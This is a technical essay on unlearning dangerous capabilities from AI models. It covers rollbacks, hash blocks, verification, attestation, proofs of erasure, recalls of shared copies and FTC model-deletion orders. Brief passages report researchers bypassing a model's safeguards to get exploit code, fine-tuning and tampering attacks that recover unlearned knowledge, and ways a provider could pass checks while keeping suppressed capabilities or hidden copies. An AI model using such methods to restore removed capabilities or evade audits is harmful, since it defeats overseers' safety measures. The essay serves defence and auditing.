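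In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two entire models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. It had received a US government order on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. 9to5Mac reported that during the suspension, new sessions in Anthropic's own products would run on the user's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions and API requests would end in an error. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter.

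None of these cases involved unlearning. There appears to be no public account of a removed capability returning through a rollback. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because a company might not notice such a failure and would have little reason to publicize it.

### Building a fallback without the capability

Suppose version 7.2 of a company's model combines unlearning with a new way of handling long documents, and the previous release, 7.1, still has the capability. Before releasing 7.2, the company can also apply unlearning to a copy of 7.1 and test the result. If the new document feature fails, engineers can switch to the unlearned copy of 7.1, which has neither the fault nor the capability.

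The company pays for a second round of unlearning and a second full set of tests. To switch quickly, it also needs the fallback on the disks of all 60 serving groups:

60 × 800 GB = 48 TB

This fallback may not help if the unlearning caused the fault, because both versions went through the same procedure. If unlearning is the only difference between 7.1 and 7.2, treating 7.1 produces 7.2 again. The company then needs a second treated version, made by another method or with gentler settings that still pass the removal tests. Retraining may restore the capability more easily in a gentler version, but that matters less if the version runs only on the company's own machines for a few days and customers cannot fine-tune it.

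Releasing the changes one at a time also helps. The company could serve the treated 7.1 for several weeks and then add the document feature. If the feature then had to be rolled back, the previous version would be a treated one that had already run normally in service. Customers would wait longer for the feature, and the first release would still need its own fallback.

A smaller model that never had the capability avoids a shared fault because it has not been through unlearning. It also needs less hardware. Customers get weaker answers while it runs, and some of their work may fail.

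The company has to test this model too, because small or old models can be more capable than their role suggests. For example, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers reach GPT-6 Luna only after using up their GPT-6 messages, yet OpenAI rates its capability as high in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

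Anthropic found something similar when it investigated the report that led to the order against Fable 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained code that exploited one software flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic regards the work as routine for defenders, so this doesn't show that Haiku can mount a serious attack. But the hypothetical company should run its 200 controller tasks on any fallback model before relying on it.

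### Keeping a log of removals

Engineers can check a removal log to see what to do when they restore an old file. Each entry should list the capability, the date, the content hashes of the known untreated versions and the hash of the treated version that replaces each one. It should also record the unlearning method, its settings and the tests the result had to pass. European data protection authorities recommend a similar practice for erasure requests.

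If a restored file matches a log entry that names a replacement, engineers only have to load the replacement. If there is no replacement, for instance because the file is an overlooked intermediate version, they have to run the unlearning on the restored weights. The log requires few resources, but it has to stay outside the backups, because a log restored from day −7 has no entry for a removal on day 0.

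Engineers also need to test the result again, because the same procedure can work on one set of weights and fail on another. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same model on four datasets, varying only the order. One dataset taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They then used the same procedure to make every copy unlearn those refusals. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after gradient ascent, so a higher number means more effective unlearning.

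| Position of the refusal data in training | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 0.12 |
| Second | 7.20 | 1.37 |
| Third | 8.22 | 2.70 |
| Last | 2.92 | −0.86 |

A fall of 2.92 makes a response about 19 times less likely, and a fall of 14.85 makes it nearly three million times less likely. In the Qwen model that learned to refuse last, refusals became more likely after unlearning.

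Yu and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified, linear model of training. If two models start with weights that differ by Δ₀, then after t steps of gradient ascent they differ by:

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ · Δ₀

I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ₀ unchanged, and M depends on the unwanted data and the size of each step. In a direction where M adds 5% per step, 50 steps multiply the difference by 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5. A slight difference between a restored model and the one the engineers originally treated can therefore become large.

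In most of these experiments, the models were slowest to unlearn whatever they had learned last. A backup saved soon after the model gained a capability might resist a procedure that worked on a later release. This is an inference, since the experiments varied the order of training and did not involve backups. They also covered only methods that use the unwanted data alone, which excludes methods like RMU that also train on harmless text.

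Running and testing the unlearning again could easily take 12 hours, so a log is more useful for rebuilding systems after a disaster than for a rollback, when customers are waiting.

### Blocking untreated versions

The list of approved hashes that protected the rollout can also stop a rollback to an untreated version, because the loading software refuses any file whose hash is not on the list. At 2.5 GB per second, hashing an 800 GB file takes 320 seconds, which adds more than five minutes to an emergency restart unless the software reads several pieces at once.

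A list of approved hashes is safer than a list of banned ones, because a banned list would let through a compressed or reformatted copy of the old model, which has a different hash. An approved list rejects any file not on it, but engineers have to add every legitimate new file, and a mistake can stop the service from loading a good model.

A rollback can also undo the block. Deployment software often restores a model's settings along with its weights. If those settings include the approved list, a rollback to day −7 restores a list that still contains version 7.1. The company should keep the list in a separate system that ordinary rollbacks cannot change. An engineer may also switch off the block during an outage if it is stopping the service from starting, so an override should require two people and trigger an alarm.

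Without a fallback, the block turns a rollback into an outage. Anthropic accepted that for API customers in June, when requests to Fable 5 returned errors. For a severe capability, an outage is usually better than serving the old model, but the company should decide this before an emergency puts people under pressure to restore service.

### A rollback three days after the removal

The hypothetical company released version 7.1 on day −7 and replaced it with 7.2 on day 0. At 2 a.m. on day 3, version 7.2 starts returning garbled text to customers with long documents. The deployment software detects the errors and automatically reloads the last version it marked as good, which is 7.1. The errors stop and every usual chart looks normal, so nobody checks which weights are running until 48 hours later.

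During that time the old version answers every request:

48 × 60 = 2,880 minutes of full traffic

That is about 22 times the 130 minutes of exposure from the slowest rollout plan considered earlier. The table shows how other preparations would change the outcome if an engineer needs 30 minutes to respond to an alarm and treating and testing an old version takes 12 hours.

| Preparation | What customers get after 2 a.m. | Minutes of full traffic on the untreated version |
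|---|---|---|
| None | Version 7.1, with the capability | 2,880 |
| An alarm for unapproved hashes | Version 7.1 until an engineer stops it | 30 |
| A hash block | Errors until engineers repair 7.2 | 0 |
| A hash block and a removal log | Errors for 12 hours, then a newly treated 7.1 if it passes its tests | 0 |
| A hash block and a treated 7.1 | The treated 7.1, without the new document feature | 0 |
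| A hash block and a smaller model | Weaker answers | 0 |

These measures work best together. The software tries the treated 7.1 first, then the smaller model if the treated 7.1 shows the same fault, and returns an error only if both fail. The log covers any older file that engineers later have to restore.

After the unprepared company takes 7.1 offline, its engineers have to clear the answer cache again because it now holds two days of responses from the old model. Any customer who fine-tuned the model during those two days has a new untreated derived model. If the weekly backup ran on day 4 and included the running service, it saved the old weights, and the last untreated backup now expires on day 95 (4 + 91) instead of day 91.

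### When software chooses the version

In a failover, software moves traffic away from a system that has stopped working, and customers get whatever version the next system holds. The software usually chooses that system with a health check, which measures whether it answers promptly and without errors, so an untreated model passes easily. The company should add the content hash to the check so that a system running unapproved weights fails. On day 0, engineers should also remove the "good" mark from every untreated version, because automatic rollbacks rely on it.

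The standby system has to read the approved list when the main region is down. Each region therefore needs its own signed copy, with an expiry date so that a region cut off for weeks does not keep using an old list. Once its copy expires, the region could load only the smaller model. This makes a long network failure more disruptive, but an outdated list might still include version 7.1.

Filters can also redirect requests automatically. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it set its filter to send blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the disputed report, which Anthropic considers acceptable because other available models can find them too. A company that has removed a capability needs to be stricter about where its filter sends requests, because the fallback model receives the ones that looked dangerous. A capability that rarely matters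 in ordinary traffic would come up constantly in those requests.

Customers' software may also choose a version. Many programs that use an API request a particular version by name, and some try another name if the first request fails. If the company still accepts requests for 7.1, a fault in 7.2 could send those customers to the old model without the company's engineers doing anything. The old name should return an error or lead to the treated 7.1, and the company should tell customers which.

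### Practising a restoration

A restoration drill shows whether these measures work together. Many companies already practise restoring backups, but they normally check only that the service starts and that its data is intact. A service that starts with version 7.1 would pass. To test for the capability as well, engineers could run the drill as follows:

1. Restore a backup from before the removal on machines with no outside connections.
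2. Let the normal automation choose and load a model, without correcting it.
3. Compare the hash of the loaded weights with the approved list.
4. Ask the loaded model harmless test questions like those that monitored the rollout.
5. Record how long it takes until an approved version is answering.
6. Destroy the restored files and confirm that none of them remain.

Step 4 needs more than one question. If the old version answers each question correctly 60% of the time, a single question has a 40% chance of failing to detect it. With five questions, the chance that all five fail to detect it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, if the results are independent. The questions can also reveal an old model that someone wrongly added to the approved list.

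The company should also rehearse an automatic rollback and a failover to each standby region, since each can load weights from a different place. It should repeat the drills after every removal, because versions that were acceptable until then are now untreated copies. The engineers who designed the safeguards should stay out of some drills, because the person on duty in a real emergency may never have heard of the removal.

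## Checking the result and what can be proved

After a removal, the company has to convince its own managers, and perhaps a regulator, that the treated version lacks the capability, that this version is the one answering customers, and that no untreated copy remains. The evidence for these claims gets weaker in that order. Testers can run the treated version as often as they like. They have to trust something that someone else's servers send them to learn what is running there. They can't find an undisclosed copy by experiment.

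### Whether the treated version lacks the capability

Testers usually start with the model's outputs. The hypothetical company's treated version solved none of its 200 controller tasks, but it could still have a small success rate. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of 200 failures in a row is:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of succeeding, the company would still have about a 5% chance of getting the test result it did, so it can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

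Test results also depend on how the questions are worded. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which paraphrasing a question, translating it or mixing it with others often recovered supposedly forgotten material. Testers should therefore ask for the same thing in many ways.

Anyone checking the result should also try a limited amount of fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes eleven attacks on models that had unlearned hazardous biology, five through the model's input and six that tampered with the model itself. No unlearning method withstood them all, and fine-tuning was especially effective. The study also examined what tampering can reveal about prompts not yet discovered, which is a reason to run fine-tuning tests even when customers can reach a model only through a chat window.

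#### Why low scores are not enough

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked tests of unlearning on models whose knowledge was known in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of 108 invented people, then used unlearning to make versions that no longer gave the answers for 48 of them. Unlearning changed only the upper layers and left the lower layers identical to the original's, so the facts were still there. For comparison, Kaleem trained other models that never saw those 48 facts.

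Kaleem scored how well each test distinguished the models that hid the facts from one that had never learned them. A score of 0.5 means it could not, and a score of 1 means it did so perfectly. Ordinary questions scored between 0.51 and 0.58, even when reworded. Three other tests scored between 0.65 and 1.00:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, tried to read the city from the model's activations.
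- A technique called the logit lens converted activations in the middle layers into predictions, to see whether the answer appeared there before later layers suppressed it.
- A fine-tuning test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, used half of the forgotten facts for retraining and the other half for testing.

These tests gave conflicting results when Kaleem applied them to ordinary unlearning methods. After RMU, the larger model (596 million parameters) scored 0.50 on the probe, as if the facts were gone, but 0.82 on the fine-tuning test. A company that relied on the probe would have passed a model that could quickly relearn those facts.

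A tester can also look for suppression using only the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rate the right city as unusually unlikely. RMU made the right city, on average, about 3,000 times less likely than it was in the never-taught model, and NPO made it far less likely still. This comparison indicated suppression in every unlearned model. But none of those models had clearly lost the facts, so the experiment does not show whether the comparison would clear a model that had.

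Kaleem's models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and a fact like a birth city is much simpler than a skill like writing attack code. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) also warns that no single-phase metric reliably predicts whether an attacker can recover suppressed knowledge. The fine-tuning test deserves the most weight because it measures the recovery the company is worried about.

For a skill such as writing attack code, the test also needs a comparison model that never had the skill. The company's fourth training checkpoint is probably the closest available. Suppose the company fine-tunes the treated version and the checkpoint on 100 controller tasks and tests both on the other 100. If the treated version solves 60 and the checkpoint solves 15, the treated version probably kept much of the skill. The comparison is imperfect because the checkpoint has had less general training.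 Testers must destroy both fine-tuned models afterwards because each can now write attack code.

### Whether the treated version is the one running

The load-time hash checks described earlier give the company's own engineers good evidence that every replica is running the version they tested. They give outsiders weaker evidence, because a dishonest or compromised server could report the approved hash while running another model.

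Hardware attestation makes this kind of lie harder, because a secure part of the machine signs the report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an arrangement that works roughly as follows:

1. The system hashes the weights, including any adapter, when it starts.
2. The person checking it sends a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old report.
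3. The secure hardware signs the hash and the random number with its own key.
4. The person checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the tested file.

Hashing the adapter matters if the company distributed its unlearning as an adapter, because a server that started without it would produce a different hash. The design also includes a signature that ties each answer to the model, the input and the system prompt. A customer could use it to check which model wrote an answer.

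An accelerator can also block the wrong model from running. In *Ascend-CC* (2024), the weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them only after checking the model and the programs that will run it. This protects against an attacker who controls the main computer.

Checking the whole model can be too slow on a phone. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system that copies a random sample of layers into secure memory and checks them for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights. This could be a poor way to tell an unlearned model from the original, which may also pass if the developer added the watermark before unlearning.

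Sampling layers has a similar weakness even without watermarks. Suppose a check compares layers with those of the treated version, and unlearning changed 3 of the model's 32 layers. The chance that a random sample of 8 includes none of the three is:

(24 × 23 × 22) ÷ (32 × 31 × 30) ≈ 41%

After five independent rounds, the chance of missing all three every time is about 1%.

Attestation covers only the machines that someone checks. All 60 of the company's known serving groups could return valid signatures while a 61st, which an engineer started without telling anyone, went unchecked.

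#### Asking test questions from outside

Customers and regulators who can't use attestation can repeatedly send test questions from different regions. In the earlier example, 6 of 66 serving groups restarted with the old weights. If requests reach groups at random and the old version answers a test question correctly 60% of the time, the chance that one question exposes it is:

6 ÷ 66 × 0.6 ≈ 5.5%

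Testers would miss the old version about 6% of the time with 50 questions and about 0.4% with 100. They need this many questions in each region, because a request sent from Europe may never reach a server in Asia. Even then, their questions would not reach a standby system that receives no traffic.

Outside questions are most useful when the company is honest but may have made a mistake. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed on image classifiers that a provider can pass output checks while leaving the model's internal representations unchanged. They propose comparing the internal activity of the original and unlearned models instead. The company would have to keep the original model until the comparison was finished, as it would to calculate Tiwary and colleagues' probability gap. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the checking system runs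 the model the company submitted, and they do not try to verify which model customers get.

### What proofs of unlearning prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot verify the removal of data by examining the new weights, because different data can produce the same weights.

Training usually averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples. If two examples would raise a weight by 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.3. Two other examples that would raise it by 0.1 and 0.5 give the same average. With enough data to choose from, a dishonest company could write a training log that replaces every batch containing the unwanted record and still ends at almost the same weights. It could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the record.

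Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can give auditable evidence only that it ran a particular algorithm. X accepts this limit. In X's replay method, an auditor can compare every bit of the result with a separate run, which has to use the same software and hardware. A match shows only that the company carried out the declared procedure.

This problem is less serious for capabilities. Weights that can produce attack code are dangerous whatever data they were trained on, and evaluators can test for that skill directly.

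#### The 2022 proposals

Researchers responded to this argument by looking for ways to prove that a company had run the agreed procedure. In the scheme from *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022), the company publishes a commitment to its model and dataset after each change. A commitment is a short value that fixes a file's contents, so the company cannot swap the file later without detection.

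The company then proves that it trained the model on the committed dataset, that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure, and that the deleted record is absent from the new dataset. Later proofs show that it has not put the record back. The proofs are SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that people can check without repeating the computation. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the idea on regression models and simple neural networks. They acknowledge that a company could add the same data again under a new identifier. They also leave it to other work to prove which model answers requests.

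That second gap matters most to anyone worried about copies. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe a company that makes a second copy of its model, removes the data from that copy and keeps serving the original. Their system builds on SISA, the sharded training method described earlier, and uses SGX, Intel's secure hardware, to attest to the training, the unlearning and later predictions. The protected memory in a widely used version of SGX was about 94 MB, so the system has to keep most of its data elsewhere and check that nobody has altered it. An 800 GB model is over 8,000 times larger than that memory.

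#### ZK-APEX

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, which appears in the proceedings of the 2026 MLSys conference, consider a company that sends a model to customers' devices. Each device adapts the model to its owner's private data. The company later wants every device to unlearn something, but the owners do not want to reveal their adapted weights. The process has four steps:

1. The company publishes a mask, which lists the weights that each device must set to zero.
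2. The device commits to its current weights and to statistics about how changing them would affect accuracy on its owner's data.
3. It sets the listed weights to zero, adjusts the others to preserve that accuracy, and commits to the result.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it calculated the new weights correctly from the old ones without revealing either.

The test used ViT-B/16, an image classifier. Accuracy on the data to forget fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as a retrained model's 50.1%. Accuracy on the owner's data hardly changed. The table compares the resources needed to prove this procedure and two others.

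| Procedure | Time to produce the proof | Proof size | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-APEX | 2 hours | About 400 MB | 10 minutes |
| One pass of gradient ascent | About 560 years | 58 TB | 3.6 hours |
| Full retraining | About 2,850 years | 298 TB | 7.6 years |

Maheri and colleagues estimated the figures for gradient ascent and retraining by scaling up from small parts of the calculation. ZK-APEX takes so much less computation because its proof checks a set of linear equations without repeating any training.

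Two hours is practical for a model of this size, about 86 million parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters is about 4,650 times larger. If proving time and proof size grew in proportion, a proof would take more than a year on the same machine and fill about 1.9 TB, over twice the size of the model. Several machines could share the work, so the time may be less of an obstacle than it looks. But the experiments do not show that the method works on models anywhere near that large.

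A valid proof shows that the device followed the unlearning procedure, but not that the procedure removed the targeted information. Maheri and colleagues test forgetting separately, since a device could correctly apply a mask that misses most of the relevant weights. They also leave deletion of the old weights out of scope, because an archival copy "may persist on the device". Their guarantee is that later answers must come from the committed new model, which separate controls are needed to enforce. A company could therefore produce a valid proof of unlearning for every model it serves and still have all its old backups.

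### Whether any untreated copy remains

Imagine two companies that show an auditor the same servers, files and test results. One has destroyed every untreated copy of its model, while the other keeps one on a drive in a safe. Any test of what the auditor receives, however thorough, gives the same result for both companies, so it cannot show whether an untreated copy remains.

An auditor can still gather evidence that a surviving copy is unlikely. The most useful evidence is a complete storage log. Suppose the log shows that the company's systems wrote 140 copies of the untreated weights and deleted 137. If the archive holds two, one copy is unaccounted for. This works only if the logging covered every system and began before anyone first saved the model. An employee who copied the weights to a personal drive may have left only a record of reading the file, so the auditor should also look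 for unexplained reads of several hundred gigabytes.

The auditor also needs protection against edited logs. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry invalidates the hashes that follow. If the auditor regularly saves the latest hash, the company cannot rewrite earlier entries undetected, though it can still fail to log an event in the first place.

Records of key destruction are useful evidence about encrypted backups, although they cannot rule out a surviving copy of the key.

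Surprise audits give people less time to hide copies of a model. An auditor can choose a server, list its files and ask engineers to restore a backup they pick. This is a good way to find a copy that someone still uses, because that copy has to be on a working machine. It is much less likely to find one on a drive that someone keeps at home.

#### Proofs of erasure

A proof of secure erasure gives stronger evidence about a single device by filling its memory with something else. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) analyses protocols for doing this. In the simplest, the person checking the device sends it enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of that data. A device that kept old files would not have had room for all the random data.

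Suppose a server has exactly 1,000 GB of storage and secretly keeps the company's 200 GB four-bit model. It can store only 80% of the random data. If it has to answer 30 random requests, the chance that it has every requested block is:

0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Sending 1,000 GB takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and it erases everything else on the server.

A device can falsely pass the check if another machine stores the random data and answers for it. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that researchers commonly assume the device gets no outside help. Bursuc and colleagues relax this assumption by timing each answer, so that a distant helper would reply too late. They had small, cheap devices in mind. In a data centre, the helper could be in the same rack, where the extra delay would be much harder to detect.

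These proofs also depend on knowing how much memory the device has, because some drives have hidden space where old data could survive. Above all, the person checking has to know that the device exists. Even if a company proved that it had erased all 60 of its serving groups, an untreated copy could remain on a forgotten laptop, because nobody would make the laptop fill its memory.

### Checking a sample of the files

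Auditors often check a sample when there are too many files to test. Suppose the company's inventory lists 89 files that it says it has replaced or treated, but 3 of them are still untreated. An auditor who picks 20 at random misses all three with probability:

(69 × 68 × 67) ÷ (89 × 88 × 87) ≈ 46%

| Files inspected | Chance of missing the only untreated file | Chance of missing all 3 untreated files |
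|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78% | 46% |
| 40 | 55% | 16% |
| 56 | 37% | 4.8% |
| 85 | 4.5% | Less than 0.01% |

Sampling works well for estimating how common a problem is, but it can easily miss a single untreated file, which is enough to restore the capability. The auditor would have to inspect 85 of the 89 files to have a 95% chance of finding it. Hashing all 89 takes about eight hours, so there is little reason to sample for that check. Sampling makes more sense for capability tests, which take longer. The auditor should first test any file whose hash is unknown.

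No sample can include a file that is missing from the inventory. Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many are missing. Suppose one team scans the storage systems and finds 80 copies, while another works from deployment records and finds 60. If 54 copies appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

80 × 60 ÷ 54 ≈ 89

Together the teams have found 80 + 60 − 54 = 86 copies, so about three are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that finding a copy in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. A drive in a desk drawer breaks that assumption because both teams will probably miss it, and then more copies are missing than the estimate suggests.

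## Copies held by others and the rules that reach them

Suppose the company had already shared its model before anyone discovered the capability. It gave the weights to a cloud provider that sells access to the model, two contractors, twelve customers who run it on their own servers, and an outside evaluator. Each of these 16 organizations has to search its own systems for copies, and the company can only ask them to do so, or stop dealing with them if they refuse.

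If each has a 95% chance of finding and deleting every copy, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 16 do so is:

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44%

At 99% each, it is still only about 85%. A recall can therefore go well almost everywhere and leave a usable copy somewhere.

### What a recall can achieve

| Who has the copy | What the developer still controls | What a recall can achieve |
|---|---|---|
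| Cloud host | The contract, and sometimes the machines and encryption keys | A quick replacement of the running model, with backups expiring later |
| Contractor | Payment and future work | Deletion of the copies the contractor knows about |
| Customer with its own servers | Updates, support and perhaps a licence key | An end to use by cooperative customers |
| Evaluator | The contract and access to future models | Deletion once the evaluator has saved its results |
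| Person who downloaded open weights | The original download page | Fewer new downloads |
| Thief | Nothing | Nothing directly |

A company that rents machines from a cloud host can replace the weights itself. If the host runs the model as its own service, the host's engineers have to replace them, and they need the list of approved hashes to keep an old copy from being put back into use.

Customers' own servers are harder to reach because some have no outside connection. A developer can supply encrypted weights that need a new key every 30 days. If it stops issuing keys at a random moment, each customer's copy stops working after 15 days on average and 30 at most. The method fails if a customer has already saved a decrypted copy. A hospital or power company may also refuse this arrangement, because a fault at the developer could stop its own systems.

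Evaluators are few and usually cooperative, but the recall notice should also cover any versions they fine-tuned while testing the unlearning. An evaluator that tests through an API never receives the weights, so the developer has nothing to recall.

A thief will ignore a recall and may learn from a public announcement what the stolen file can do. The company can still privately send the file's content hash to model-sharing sites so they can block exact copies, but reformatted or compressed copies would get through.

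### Withdrawn models that stayed available

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The version based on Mixtral-8x22B has about 141 billion parameters, or 282 GB at 16 bits. Downloading it takes about 38 minutes over a 1-gigabit connection.

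OctoAI, a company that hosted open models for customers, began hosting WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it appeared and was still inviting people to try it after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching hosting services for the name WizardLM could have missed it.

Runway's image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been in use for about two years when its original Hugging Face page disappeared, in August 2024 according to the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai. IEEE Spectrum describes the model as particularly implicated in producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

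Nair, a developer, said that programs loading the model in one common way should still work after the removal if the user's machine had a cached copy of the original files. Programs without a cached copy could no longer look up the settings they needed, but users could point them to another page. ZXC172 offered an archive copy for this reason in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* page lists another replacement with a count of 2.36 million, apparently its recent downloads.

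In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four voices. On 5 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code after finding people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The weights of the largest version are still available through *vibevoice-models*, which traces them to a copy that another user uploaded on 4 September. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft had already taken the weights down by then.

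The VibeVoice mirror's maintainers say that Microsoft's audible disclaimer, hidden watermark and request logging are all built into the weights and survive in the mirror. That can't be right for the logging, which needs a server to record the requests, so anyone can run the model at home without Microsoft's logs.

None of these developers was trying to remove a capability from every copy. WizardLM-2's makers had only missed a test, and they promised to release the model again once they had completed the test. But the cases show that by the time a developer notices a problem with a published model, other people probably have the weights.

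### What an unlearned successor changes

Suppose the company had published version 7.1 and now publishes 7.2, with the capability unlearned. Someone who downloaded 7.1 still has that file, which will work without further contact with the company. People who want the capability have a good reason to keep the old version.

The old version may even remain on the company's own page. Hugging Face keeps models in repositories with a version history, so uploading 7.2 over 7.1 leaves the earlier files available to anyone who requests that revision. Some programs always load a fixed revision and would keep loading 7.1. To withdraw 7.1, the company has to remove the old revisions or the whole repository.

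Releasing 7.2 also lets anyone who kept 7.1 compare the two for clues to the deleted text, as in the attack by Wu and colleagues.

Removing a model from well-known sites still makes it harder for casual users to find. The effect depends on the model's size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary home computer with a graphics card, so anyone with the file can use it. The Mixtral-based WizardLM-2 needs several data-centre processors to run at a normal speed, so most people would use it through a hosting service. If those services drop a large model, many people lose practical access even though the file still circulates.

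The count beside the Stable Diffusion replacement suggests that much of the remaining use goes through a few convenient pages. Removing those pages could reduce use considerably, but the host has to cooperate. During an earlier dispute over the rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face flagged the page and waited for a formal legal request before going further (discussion, *Report: Legal issue(s)*). A developer that wants faster action over a dangerous capability should agree on a procedure with the main hosts in advance.

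None of this does much to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one working copy. A company that has published its weights can therefore still make claims only about its own systems and pages.

### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, in which the FTC required the deletion of algorithms derived even partly from data taken illegally from Facebook users.

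#### Everalbum

The next case concerned Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept photos after promising to delete them. The settlement became final in 2021. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data, which includes photos of their faces.

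That wording is broad enough to include backups and compressed versions, although the order does not mention them. It would also cover many unlearned models. If Everalbum had edited a model to remove the influence of users' data, it would still have developed that model partly with their data. A model retrained from scratch without the data would be allowed.

The order did not require Everalbum to tell anyone else to delete anything, but it bound people working in concert with the company if they had received notice of the order. That might include a contractor acting on the company's behalf, but probably not an independent customer that had bought a model.

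Everalbum had to send the FTC written statements, sworn under penalty of perjury, to show that it had complied. The FTC could also interview staff and demand records. In its one-year compliance report, the company, by then renamed Paravision, covered deletion in one sentence, saying that it had submitted the required statements on time. Elsewhere it reported that it had not used data from the app to train any of the technology it was selling.

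A sworn statement deters lying, because an executive who knowingly signs a false one risks prosecution. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, since an executive who doesn't know about a backup can sincerely swear that every model is gone. The order didn't require a list of files, hashes or storage systems, any of which could have exposed such a mistake.

#### WW International and Rite Aid

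In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty to settle an FTC case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC announced that the company also had to destroy any work product that used data collected illegally from children. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, nothing indicated which algorithms this requirement would cover, or whether there were any. An outsider can hardly check that models were deleted if nobody has identified them.

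The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went furthest in dealing with other people's copies. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete photos and videos of customers used for facial recognition, along with any models derived from them. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to:

- identify everyone outside government who had received the images or anything derived from them
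- send each recipient the complaint and the order
- instruct them to delete the material, including derived models
- demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC within ten days of receiving them

This is close to the procedure the hypothetical company needs for its 16 recipients. Its main weakness is that Rite Aid had to demand confirmation, but an independent recipient did not necessarily have to give it. The exception for government bodies leaves another gap, because a police force that had received the images or a derived model would not be told to delete them.

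All three orders dealt with how companies had obtained or used people's data. A model that learned from lawfully obtained manuals how to attack industrial controllers would not fit that pattern, however dangerous it was.

### Where these orders stand in 2026

The FTC has become less enthusiastic about model deletion as a remedy. In late March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regarded deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", according to Law360. He added that all options remained open but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

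Another FTC decision points in the same direction. Ensor and Feldman (2026) report in *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* that in December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it found that the case unduly burdened innovation. The order restricted what Rytr could sell but did not require it to delete a model, so this is only indirect evidence. President Trump's Executive Order 14179 had required agencies to reconsider actions that conflicted with his AI policy. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls it a significant shift in federal policy. He dealt with the earlier approach as one of the lawyers who signed the settlement for Rite Aid.

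On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 OkCupid had given about 3 million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai, which trained facial-recognition models on them. The settlement did not require Clarifai to delete the photos or the models, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*.

Clarifai, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing, deleted the 3 million OkCupid user photos anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and confirmed it to Representative Lori Trahan's office on 16 April, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that some Democrats had criticized the settlement as too weak.

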